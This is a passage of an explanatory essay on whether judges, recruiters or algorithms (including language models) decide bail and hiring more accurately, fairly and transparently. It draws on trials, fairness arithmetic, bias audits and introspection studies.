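No case in the trial was decided by the score alone, but the researchers could calculate a range for how well it would have done. In 195 of the 943 cases without a printout, the judge gave a signature bond where the score recommended cash bail, and the records show how those people behaved. In another 89, the judge required cash bail where the score recommended a signature bond, so nobody knows how those people would have behaved under a signature bond.

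Suppose that 140 of the 195 had no new arrest. Following the score would have meant needless bail for those 140, and would have spared at most the 89 people in the other group. The score would therefore have produced at least 51 more cases of needless bail than the judge, whatever the missing outcomes were.

Using this kind of reasoning, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score alone would have led to substantially more needless bail, with no clear difference in the number of people who got a signature bond and had a new arrest. Whether that makes the score worse overall depends on how much each error matters:

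total cost = signature bonds followed by a new arrest + w × needless bail

Here w is the harm of one case of needless bail relative to one signature bond followed by an arrest. The researchers tried weights from 0.01 to 100. The judge was clearly better than the score when w was at least 1.78, and below that the data did not show which was better. For missed court dates and new violent crime, the earlier version of the article reports that the score made significantly more errors than the judge, even when the two kinds of error counted equally.

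The researchers then gave the score's inputs to Llama 3, a language model from Meta, and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. Llama 3 was also harsher than the judge and would have imposed needless bail more often. Again, there was no clear difference in how often people who needed bail would have been released.

This is weak evidence about language models in general. Llama 3 dates from 2024 and is far less capable than current models. The researchers did not give it the police officer's account or anything the lawyers said, although language models are good at reading such material. They also did not train it on the outcomes of past cases, so it had to decide from general knowledge how much risk justified cash bail. The experiment shows that an institution cannot safely hand bail decisions to a model just by asking it for an answer, but not how well a newer model would do with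 the whole file or after training on outcomes.

### Why the results differ

The New York algorithm learned from a very large number of local cases and could use complicated combinations of facts, while the Public Safety Assessment is a much simpler score designed to work anywhere in the United States. It seems to have worked poorly in Dane County, where Danser and colleagues found that people with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than people with low scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one real example of courts or parole boards using advanced machine learning to predict crime, at Pennsylvania's parole board, so we can learn little from New York's results about the scores that most courts actually have. The reviewers also found mixed evidence that machine learning predicts crime better than older methods, so replacing those scores with it might not help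 everywhere.

The studies also used different cut-offs. In New York, the main comparison had the algorithm jail as many people as the judges did, so it tested only whether the algorithm or the judges were better at choosing whom to jail. In Dane County, the score recommended cash bail for over a third of people, while the judge required it for a quarter. The score's lower cut-off may therefore explain some of its extra unnecessary bail recommendations, and a county could raise that cut-off without improving the score's predictions.

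A different cut-off might not have made the score useful, though. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for the best rule for when the judge should defer to the score. They found it was best to follow it only for people with fairly high scores and a warning flag for violence, and the guaranteed gain was a 0.4 percentage point fall in the error rate. They counted a benefit only if it held under the worst assumption about the missing outcomes, so the true gain could be larger.

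The same score can seem harsh compared with one group of judges and lenient compared with another. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, report on a related trial of 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing. When the judges did not see the score, they required cash bail against its advice in 52.7 per cent of all cases and were more lenient than its advice in only 5 per cent. The contrast with Wisconsin is partly due to local policy, since each place writes its own rules for turning the scores into a recommendation.

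In Utah, too, whether the score seemed to improve judges' decisions depended on how heavily each kind of harm was weighted. Judges who saw the score were less harsh, so the more harm the researchers assigned to cash bail itself, the better those judges' decisions looked. People who think bail does little harm and crime does a great deal may prefer the decisions of judges who did not see the score.

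The decisions also differ in what they can achieve. Jail reliably stops people from missing court while they are in it. Cash bail may not change anything, because some people pay and leave, and others would have behaved well anyway. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5 per cent of people arrested in Dane County would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. Yet the error count treats cash bail as correct for anyone who would have had a new arrest on a signature bond, even if bail would not have prevented the arrest. So a perfect prediction of who will misbehave might barely reduce crime there, and the lack of any effect in the trial is not good evidence that judges predict as well as algorithms can.

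### Feedback and tidy information in the laboratory

Laboratory studies avoid selective labels by using cases with known outcomes, and they give people and algorithms much the same facts. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, recruited members of the public online to read short descriptions of defendants in Broward County, Florida, which gave each person's age, sex, current charge and criminal history. Participants predicted whether each defendant would be arrested again within two years, and learned after each answer whether they were right.

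On average, individuals were right about 62 per cent of the time. The majority view of 20 participants was right 67 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use. A formula using only age and number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS. The study reflects poorly on COMPAS, but it is weaker evidence for human judgement, because untrained people matched the score only when they were given a short list of relevant facts and their answers were combined.

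Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result. They then found that algorithms did better than people on three other sets of cases, especially when participants were not told after each answer whether they were right. Algorithms also did better when everyone received a longer list of facts about each defendant. The extra facts helped the algorithms, but people struggled to use them.

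Feedback probably helped people partly by teaching them how common reoffending was. In one set of cases, only about 11 per cent of defendants had a new arrest for a violent crime. Someone who always predicted "no" would have been right 89 per cent of the time, but participants without feedback were right only about 60 per cent of the time because they predicted far too much violence. Just telling them the overall rate might have removed much of the algorithm's lead without making them better at distinguishing between defendants.

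Real bail judges get little feedback, so they are more like the participants who received none. They also have to pick out the relevant facts from a police report, a criminal record and what two lawyers say, which is harder than reading a short description. But they can learn things at a hearing that the laboratory participants couldn't.

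## Whether people or algorithms treat those they judge more fairly

A judge and an algorithm can make the same number of mistakes but distribute them differently. Fairness requires treating similar people alike and not letting most of the mistakes fall on one group. Algorithms are usually better at treating similar people alike, provided their data include the relevant facts. Neither people nor algorithms are generally better at distributing mistakes fairly between groups, because past discrimination affects both human judgement and data, and because some measures of group fairness are mathematically incompatible, whoever makes the decision.

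### Similar defendants before different magistrates

The later Harris County bail rulings, which Manchanda and colleagues modelled with small decision trees, show how much a ruling can depend on the magistrate. For each pair of magistrates, the researchers drew about 1,000 cases decided by one of the two and matched each with two similar cases, one decided by the same magistrate and one by the other. They judged similarity from the record, giving extra weight to facts such as the type of offence and the defendant's age. Magistrates agreed with their own rulings on similar cases about 76 per cent of the time, and with a colleague's only about 55 per cent.

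The 55 per cent figure would be close to random guessing, as the researchers describe it, only if about half of the rulings went each way. Magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5 per cent of the 22,361 cases, so two rulings picked at random from the full dataset would match about 71 per cent of the time (0.825² + 0.175²). The sample behind the 55 per cent was probably more evenly divided. The gap between the two figures suggests that a defendant's chances depended a good deal on which of the 21 magistrates was sitting.

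Some of the disagreement may come from differences between the cases rather than between the magistrates. A program given only the details of a case correctly identified the magistrate who heard it about 13 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent by chance, so the magistrates did not hear quite the same mix of cases.

The models also give some idea of how the magistrates differed. Age helped to predict the rulings of all 21, and the number of earlier warrants helped for 19. Other factors mattered to some magistrates and hardly at all to others. For defendants aged 24 or under, the models of two particular magistrates gave opposite answers in 94 per cent of cases. Whether the defendant was black was among the 15 most useful predictors for 12 of the 21. That is a reason to investigate those 12 magistrates, but it does not show in which direction race affected their rulings, or whether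 it was a proxy for something missing from the data.

About 18 per cent of the rulings fitted none of the trees, which shows how much depends on the record. On one of the 100 forms the researchers checked, someone had ticked two kinds of bond that a defendant cannot receive together. In another case, the magistrate released a man who had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere.

Two more of the cases look identical in the data, since both men were charged with assaulting a family member. One had threatened a woman and slammed a car door on her ankle. The other had repeatedly punched his wife and had also hit their three-month-old child. The magistrate gave the first man a personal bond and refused one to the second. An algorithm given only the charge and the criminal history would have treated them alike, which few people would call fair.

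This is good evidence that consistency requires a good record, but weaker evidence that magistrates depart from their usual pattern only when a case warrants it. Many hearing records probably contain some detail missing from the data, so the researchers would also have to read rulings that the trees did reproduce to see whether such details were rarer there.

### Why measures of fairness conflict

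Suppose a court flags some defendants as likely to reoffend. In group A, 500 of 1,000 defendants would reoffend, compared with 200 of 1,000 in group B. In both groups, 80 per cent of the flags are correct, and the court flags 80 per cent of those who would reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Would not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
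| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 80% |
| Share of reoffenders flagged | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The false positive rate is the share wrongly flagged among people who would not have reoffended. A harmless person in group A is four times as likely to get a flag as a harmless person in group B, even though a flag means the same thing in both groups. The cause is a general relationship between the measures:

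false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × t

Here p is the share of the group who would reoffend, v is the share of flags that are right, and t is the share of reoffenders who get a flag. If two groups have the same v and t but different p, their false positive rates must differ, unless every flag is right or no reoffender gets a flag.

The court could equalise the false positive rates by flagging more people in group B, but a smaller share of its flags there would be correct. Suppose it flags 340 people, including 180 of the 200 reoffenders and 160 people who would not reoffend. The false positive rate is now 20 per cent in both groups, but only 53 per cent of the flags in group B are correct. The change wrongly flags another 120 people in group B without reducing the number wrongly flagged in group A.

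A well-known dispute about COMPAS, a commercial risk score, arose from this conflict. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants in Broward County who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated about 45 per cent of black defendants as higher risk, compared with about 24 per cent of white ones. The company that sold COMPAS replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims could be true, because ProPublica compared defendants who did not reoffend, while the company compared defendants with the same score.

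The same arithmetic applies when people make the predictions. Dressel and Farid asked volunteers to predict reoffending from short descriptions of Broward County defendants. Even when the descriptions left out race, the volunteers' majority view wrongly predicted a new arrest for about 37 per cent of the black defendants who had none, and for about 27 per cent of the white ones. The figures for COMPAS were about 40 and 25 per cent, so replacing the score with these people would have narrowed the gap a little without closing it. A judge who satisfies one measure of fairness will also usually fail another, even if nobody has tallied the judge's decisions to check.

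Better engineering cannot remove the conflict either. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, considered every possible rule for making a yes-or-no decision from a given set of facts, and worked out which rules achieve the most for the decider at each level of fairness. The best achievable combinations depend on the population, the decider's aims and the chosen measure of fairness, not on how programmers build the system. The best rules set separate cut-offs for each group, and under some measures they select people with a lower chance of success over people in the same group with a higher one. For example, a bank that had to show equal repayment rates across groups of approved borrowers could partly do so by turning away the safest applicants from one group. Wilms and Heitz conclude that choosing a measure is a philosophical problem as well as a mathematical one.

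### How bias enters an algorithm

People who build an algorithm have to choose what it predicts, and a poor choice can harm a group even when the predictions are accurate. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) describes the best-known example, a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to pick out patients with complex needs for extra care. It predicted the cost of each patient's care, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But the health system had spent less on black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because black patients had more trouble getting care.

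The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for black and white patients. Yet at the score that led to automatic selection for the programme, black patients had about 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Removing that difference would have raised the proportion of black patients among those selected from about 18 to 47 per cent. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which amounts to choosing a better yᵢ in the earlier formula for learning from examples. This version reduced the excess illness among black patients by 84 per cent.

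Courts face a similar problem when they use a score that predicts new arrests. Police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others, so two people who commit the same offences may have different chances of arrest, and predicting arrests more accurately would not correct that difference.

Removing race from the inputs does not make an algorithm neutral, because other inputs carry some of the same information. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the example of age. Black defendants in American data tend to be younger than white defendants, so a score that counts youth as a risk will rate them as riskier on average. Leaving out a trait can also do harm. Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a score that ignores sex can overstate women's risk. Dropping the point that Harris County's old form added for being male might have meant jailing more women who posed little risk, even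 though the point looks like discrimination against men.

### How bias enters human rulings

Judges in New York City released white defendants at a rate 6.8 percentage points higher than black defendants. That gap alone does not prove discrimination, because the two groups might have differed in how many people would miss court or commit a new offence if released. Comparing only defendants with the same charge and record does not settle the matter either, because it would miss any unfairness caused by judges giving too much weight to an item that is more common on black defendants' records.

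In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) therefore compared defendants who would have behaved the same way if released. They needed to know only the average rate of misconduct in each group if everyone were released, which they estimated from the results of very lenient judges, much as Angelova and colleagues did.

In an invented example, a judge releases 80 of 100 white defendants, and 16 of them get into trouble. The lenient judges' results suggest that 25 of the 100 would have got into trouble if all had been released. The judge therefore released 64 of the 75 who would have behaved well, or 85 per cent. The same judge releases 70 of 100 black defendants, 20 of whom get into trouble, and the estimate for the whole group is 35. The judge therefore released 50 of the 65 who would have behaved well, or 77 per cent. The gap in release rates is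 ten points overall and about eight points among those who would have behaved well.

In the real data, at least 4.2 points of the 6.8-point gap remained, or 62 per cent. About 87 per cent of judges released white defendants at a higher rate than black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Experience doesn't seem to have solved the problem, since the disparities were larger among judges who were not newly appointed.

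This measure is closely related to the false positive rate, and the example of the two groups shows that such gaps can arise without ill will when average risks differ. We therefore cannot conclude that 87 per cent of the judges were prejudiced. Using a further model, Arnold and colleagues found two causes. One was racial bias, where a judge holds black defendants to a stricter standard or believes a false stereotype. The other was statistical discrimination, where a judge treats a real difference between group averages as evidence about an individual.

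Another way to test for discrimination is to compare people who seemed equally risky at the time. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) does this with 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011. Police frisked 44 per cent of the white people they stopped, 57 per cent of the black people and 58 per cent of the Hispanic people. The gap between white people and the other two groups shrank to 3 or 4 percentage points when the researchers adjusted for everything the officers had written on their forms. When they adjusted only for each person's estimated chance of carrying a weapon, the gap was about 15 points, larger than without adjustment, because the white people whom police stopped were more likely to have one.

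The two adjustments produce such different results because officers recorded reasons for suspicion, such as "furtive movements", that correlated with race but did little to predict weapons. An officer may sincerely have felt that someone was moving furtively, but a statistician who accepts that feeling as a good reason will miss most of the disparity. Only 1.7 per cent of frisks found a weapon, so officers had plenty of feedback that their suspicions were usually wrong.

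The risk estimates came from people whom police frisked, which is the selective labels problem again. Jung and colleagues calculated that large gaps would remain even if their estimates were wrong by an average of half the 1.7 per cent rate. Their test also relies on one particular view of fairness. An algorithm that applied a single cut-off to accurate estimates of risk would pass it but could still fail the test that Arnold and colleagues used, because people who turn out to be harmless differ in how risky they look beforehand.

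### Finding discrimination in an algorithm

Judges and recruiters rarely admit to discriminating, and may not know that they do. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue that an algorithm's decisions should be easier to examine. People choose what the algorithm predicts, which facts it uses and which past cases it learns from, and an investigator can look at each choice. The investigator can also change one fact about an applicant, such as their name, and run the algorithm again, whereas a recruiter can't forget the first application before judging the changed one.

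Researchers can still test recruiters as a group by sending employers fictitious applications that differ only in the name, but measuring a small effect this way takes a lot of work. In the largest American experiment of this kind, the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large firms and found that a distinctively black name lowered the chance of a reply by about two percentage points.

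Kleinberg and his co-authors acknowledge that the law would have to require suitable records, because their argument depends on investigators having access to the algorithm and its data. A study of pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers, shows what such access can achieve. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as appetite for risk, and for each job the company trained a model to recognise people who played like the employer's current staff. It also tried to remove racial bias from every model.

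The company's researchers had already checked its recommendations against an American standard called the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, regulators may investigate if one group's success rate is less than four fifths of the most successful group's and the difference is too large to be due to chance. Overall, the models recommended 52.5 per cent of black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the test.

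Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained the records of about four million applications under an agreement that gave the company no veto over their findings. They argue that each job needs its own check, because an algorithm that recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses could still produce equal rates overall. Most applicants had not stated their race, so the researchers could not check every job. Black applicants fell below the four-fifths standard in 10.6 per cent of the jobs they did check, after a correction for testing so many jobs at once. The jobs where they fell below it received about 26 per cent of black applicants' applications.

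Failing the four-fifths rule does not prove that a model is unfair, because an employer may be able to show that the games predict good work. The study did not examine whether they do. But outsiders found a pattern that was not visible in the company's own published figures, and most people rejected by software have no outsiders investigating on their behalf. Discrimination by an algorithm that is kept secret is little easier to detect than discrimination by a recruiter who won't explain their decisions.

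### What audits of language models in hiring have found

Anyone who can prompt a language model can test it for discrimination, so audits of these models are now common. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, copied the design of the 83,000-application experiment. They gave 14 models real job adverts and pairs of invented candidates who were identical except for a distinctively black or white name, then asked whether each candidate should get a telephone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs.

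GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points, about as much as the human employers had. Of the 13 models released since then, nine favoured black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5 also favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' training against bias overcorrected at first and then improved, but they did not test that explanation.

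A model can treat individuals unequally even when the average gap between groups is zero. GPT-3.5 gave different answers to the two candidates in 1,396 pairs, favouring the white name in 953 and the black name in 443. If those two numbers had been equal, there would have been no racial gap, but the model would still have treated the candidates differently in nearly 6 per cent of pairs because of their names alone. One small model from Meta did so in about 15 per cent of pairs, and the best of the later models did so in about 2 per cent. Language models therefore lack the perfect consistency of a points form.

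The result also depends on what the model has to decide. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate a suitable salary. All five gave the male versions more on average, by between 0.98 and 2.82 per cent. Besides changing the name, title and pronouns, the researchers described the men with words such as "decisive" and the women with words such as "empathetic", as real references often do. A smaller test separated the two kinds of change. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap, and the adjectives accounted for the rest. Differences by race were less consistent. The five models included GPT-3.5 and other older systems, so current ones may do better. Even so, an employer who checked only a model's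 interview decisions could miss a bias in its salary offers.

Context also affects how language models judge job candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Keita and colleagues, 2026) reports on six models that anyone can download and run. Assertive language in job adverts lowered the models' scores for female candidates, and coded hints of exclusion lowered their scores for candidates who were not white. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, in which simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic details about the employer. The models in that study then favoured black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points.

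These audits measure whether a name or a phrase changes a model's answer, not whether the model picks good workers. They do show that a model's bias can reverse between releases. A review of more than 140 field experiments in 30 countries, which Keita and colleagues cite, found that discrimination by human employers was widespread and had changed little over time. Developers can evidently change a model much faster than that, but an employer who tested last year's model knows little about its replacement.

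### When many institutions use the same algorithm

An algorithm used by many firms can reject the same applicant at all of them, whereas a biased recruiter can do so at only one. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) describe how one employer after another rejected Kyle Behm, an American applicant. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring test, which seems to have marked him down because of a mental health condition. A government can repeat an error on an even larger scale. Australia's Robodebt scheme applied the same faulty method of averaging income to hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients.

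Among people in the pymetrics records who applied for four jobs, the company's models recommended 10 per cent for none of them. The models turned down about 42 per cent of applications on average, so if each decision had been independent, the figure would have been roughly 3 per cent (0.42⁴). Among people who applied for ten jobs, 4 per cent were recommended for none, whereas independent decisions at that average rate would have produced hardly any such cases. Bommasani and colleagues allowed for differences between jobs and still found more repeated rejection than chance would produce at every number of applications. One reason is that the company reused each person's game results for up to 330 days, so one poor performance could count against someone in later applications.

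The researchers then looked at the 83,000 applications to 108 firms, most of which probably did not share a screening company. The number of candidates whom every firm rejected was almost exactly what we would expect if the firms had decided independently. The researchers take this as evidence that repeated rejection is distinctive of shared algorithms.

That comparison is less convincing than it looks, because Kline and his colleagues invented those candidates and made them about equally attractive, so there were no weak candidates for every firm to reject. Real applicants differ in ability, so competent recruiters working separately would also tend to turn down the same unsuitable people, and some of the repeated rejections at pymetrics may have been correct. We can't tell how many were mistakes without knowing how the rejected people would have done in the job.

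Whether people were rejected everywhere also depended partly on where they applied. When the company ran 939 applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant passed at least 52. In a more realistic simulation, in which people applied only to jobs related to those they had already tried, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 per cent, whereas 10 would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

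Hedden and Raghavan doubt that a shared algorithm excludes more people overall, because when the number of jobs is fixed, the choice of algorithm changes who misses out but not how many do. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates. If both use the same ranking, the candidate ranked third gets no job. If they use different rankings, one candidate still gets no job, and it may be someone both firms ranked second. Hedden and Raghavan add that bias may be easier to find and correct in one shared algorithm than in the combined effect of many.

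This reply works best for jobs, where the number of openings is fixed. A court has no fixed number of people to release, and a bank can make more loans if more applicants seem sound. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if every decider approves anyone above a set score, a person is more likely to get at least one approval when the deciders use different algorithms. They also think that institutions lose information when they all rely on one algorithm, for the same reason that averaging the judgements of 29 psychologists gave better diagnoses than relying on a typical one. A single algorithm that combined several others could recover that benefit, if the companies that own them cooperated.

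Firms that buy models from different suppliers may still reject many of the same applicants. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had been guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. The researchers also simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 per cent (0.75²⁰) if the rankings had been random. Some of the applicants the models shut out may have been unsuited to the job.

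Human decision-makers are not independent of one another either. If 87 per cent of New York's judges released white defendants more readily than comparable black defendants, a black defendant could not escape the disparity just by being assigned a different judge. But people vary more in how they judge an individual, as the Harris County magistrates did, so someone misjudged by one may do better with the next. The philosopher Kathleen Creel proposes that firms using algorithms randomise some decisions to give rejected applicants a similar chance. An employer who did so would sometimes have to tell a rejected applicant that an equally qualified one had been chosen by chance.

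## How well people and machines explain their own decisions

Someone rejected by a recruiter, a judge or a language model usually gets a plausible reason that they cannot easily check, whereas an applicant rejected by lottery would be told the true reason. Experiments suggest that neither people nor language models can reliably identify what decided a case, while a simple points score can show it exactly.

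### Four things called transparency

People use the word "transparency" for at least four things, which D. M.'s bail hearing can illustrate.

- **Stating a reason.** The hearing officer did this when he told D. M. that the decision was "based on all your priors".
- **Stating the true cause.** This means naming the facts that made the difference. If the officer would have refused a bond to a man with a clean record too, the convictions were not the true cause.
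- **Allowing inspection.** Outsiders can read the procedure that produced the decision. Anyone could read Harris County's bail schedule, but nobody could read the officer's thinking.
- **Allowing tests on altered cases.** An investigator changes one fact and sees whether the decision changes. Nobody could rerun D. M.'s hearing with one conviction instead of five.

A person or machine can give a reason for a decision, its cause, or the mechanism behind it without giving the other two. Testing can reveal the cause even when the mechanism is too complicated to follow, and a fluent reason may reveal nothing about the cause or the mechanism.

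### What people know about their own reasons

Psychologists can check the reasons people give for a decision by changing one factor without drawing attention to it. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes several such experiments. In one, presented as a consumer survey, 52 people judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

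People also name causes that had no effect. Some students watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall outside, and 55 per cent of them said the noise had lowered their ratings. But the group as a whole rated the film no lower than students who had watched in quiet.

Nisbett and Wilson think people answer such questions by working out what would plausibly cause a response like theirs, much as an onlooker would. In one experiment, 152 students read an extract from a John Updike novel, some with a description of a baby's messy crib and some without. The description made no detectable difference to how moving they found the extract. But 86 per cent of those who had read it said it had increased the impact, and students who had not read it predicted much the same effect, so the readers' reports were no more accurate than the other students' guesses.

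On this account, people correctly identify the cause of a decision they made when that cause is obvious and plausible. A judge who refuses bail because of a murder charge probably knows that the charge was the reason. People's explanations should be least reliable about influences they would not expect, such as an accent or the order of the day's cases, and these are often what the person affected most needs to know about.

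The experiments have weaknesses, several of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would matter were no better than the participants' reports. Some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Others may have named a cause that was in fact more important. For example, students who had memorised the words "ocean" and "moon" together were expected to name Tide more often when asked for a detergent. Word pairs like this doubled the frequency of the target answers, from 10 to 20 per cent. About half of the students who gave those answers would therefore probably have done so anyway, and one who explained "My mother uses Tide" may have been right.

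*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical defence of introspection, argues that sceptics confuse the process of deciding with its psychological causes. Someone might know that they compared the stockings and chose the pair that felt softest, without knowing why it felt softest. This is a reasonable defence of self-knowledge, but it is little help to someone who wants to contest a decision, such as an applicant who needs to know why they seemed "less impressive" to a recruiter.

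### Reasons for choices people did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had turned down, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at once in only 46 of 354 such trials, or 13 per cent. The figure was no more than 26 per cent even when it included people who said later that they had noticed.

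Some participants justified their choice by citing a feature that only the switched face had. Raters who did not know which explanations were for switched faces found them as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. The researchers named the effect choice blindness. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) reports similar results for jam and tea. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. *Choice Blindness* (2011), an overview by the same research group, extends the effect to moral judgements and voting intentions.

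But people may notice a switch and say nothing. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) describes an experiment in which 41 people chose between photographs and a computer switched eight of their choices. They objected to 56 per cent of the switches at the time. After the researchers revealed the trick, participants identified 84 per cent of the switched choices and rarely picked a genuine one. Their pupils had also widened at switched pictures, including those they had not objected to. A second experiment used faces, as the original had. Its 23 participants objected to 60 per cent of the switches but later identified only 43 per cent, which is weaker evidence that people notice switches without saying so.

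These results suggest that people are less blind to their choices, but they give hardly any more reason to trust the explanations people offer. Ten people in the first experiment never objected. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing those pictures anyway. So a convincing explanation is poor evidence even that the speaker believes it. However, little depended on these choices, and a judge would surely notice if a clerk recorded a release as a detention.

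### What judges say and what predicts their rulings

Judges decide more serious matters and have more practice at giving reasons. The law often lists factors for them to weigh, and they may claim to weigh every one, as Harris County's hearing officers did. Researchers can check such claims by recording the facts of many cases and seeing which facts predict the rulings.

Ebbesen and Konecni (1975), in *Decision Making and Information Integration in the Courts*, studied how judges in San Diego set bail. When 18 judges set bail in invented robbery cases, the defendant's ties to the area, such as a job and family nearby, mattered most, and the prosecutor's recommendation and the criminal record also counted. Observers then sat in on 106 real cases before five judges, where the prosecutor's recommendation predicted the amount of bail far better than anything else. Once the researchers had allowed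 for both sides' recommendations, local ties and criminal record did not detectably improve the prediction.

The judges in the first study knew that a student was surveying them, and may have answered according to how they thought bail should work. But neither study asked judges to explain their decisions, and a prosecutor's recommendation can predict a ruling either because the judge follows it or because the judge and prosecutor respond to the same facts. Ten years later, Ebbesen and Konecni (1985), in *Criticisms of the Criminal Justice System*, drew on a wider range of evidence about bail, sentencing and plea bargaining. They concluded that the policies guiding these decisions differ from the ones the decision-makers believe they follow, and are often simple.

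In *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way*, Dhami (2001) compared English magistrates' decisions with the facts they reported as influential. A rule based on checking a few facts and deciding on just one of them predicted the decisions better than rules based on weighing all the facts. For some magistrates, the deciding fact was not one listed in the law on bail, yet they did not report such facts as influential. All of them were highly confident in their decisions.

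The finding that one fact decides the case may not hold in other courts. Leiser and Schatzberg (2008), in *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, compared the two kinds of rule on 639 traffic-court files and did not find the one-fact rule better. Their result does not affect Dhami's separate finding that magistrates left influential facts out of their accounts.

Even a written court opinion may list reasons that had little influence on the decision. American courts decide whether one trademark infringes another by going through a list of factors. In a 2006 study of more than 300 such rulings, the law professor Barton Beebe found that a few factors largely determined the outcome and that judges tended to adjust their findings on the others to match.

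### Why human decisions seem easier to understand

People tend to feel that they understand human decision-makers better than software. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, in *The Human Black-Box*, tested this feeling in three experiments, each with about 400 people recruited online. Participants rated how well they understood the way a person or an algorithm makes a decision, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Half first had to explain the process in detail, writing "GAP" wherever they did not know something.

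| Decider | Average rating without explaining first | Average rating after trying to explain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge assessing risk | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm assessing risk | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter watching video interviews | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm analysing video interviews | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist reading scans | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm reading scans | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Trying to explain lowered the ratings for people much more than the ratings for algorithms, which suggests that participants had been more overconfident about understanding people. For the judge and the radiologist, little of the original gap between person and algorithm remained.

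Bonezzi and colleagues think that people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that an expert does the same. In a further experiment, some participants first described how they differed from a radiologist. Their ratings fell by 0.36 points when they tried to explain the radiologist's method, compared with 1.06 points for those who had not described the differences. Describing how they differed from an algorithm had no clear effect on the ratings for the algorithm.

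The participants had no information about how either decider worked, and they rated only how well they felt they understood it. The experiments therefore show that a feeling of understanding is a poor guide to actual understanding, not that human decisions are as hard to understand as software. Young (2022), in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable*, suggests that a long and competitive career may be another reason to trust an expert who gives no explanation, because it implies sound judgement. But among the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied, experience did not predict which were better.

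### A model whose arithmetic is the decision

An interpretable model is small and simple enough for a person to read its factors and weights. Here is an invented one for predicting missed court dates:

| Fact | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Missed a court date in the past two years | 2 |
| Missed a court date before that | 1 |
| Already had another charge pending | 1 |
| Is under 25 | 1 |

Suppose the form recommends cash bail for anyone with three points or more. A man of 30 scores 3 if he missed a court date last year (2 points) and has another charge pending (1 point). The same sum produces and explains his score, so the explanation cannot leave out the true cause. He can also work out that without the pending charge he would score 2, and the form would not recommend cash bail. If he missed court because he was in custody elsewhere, as happened to a man in Harris County, he knows which item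 to challenge.

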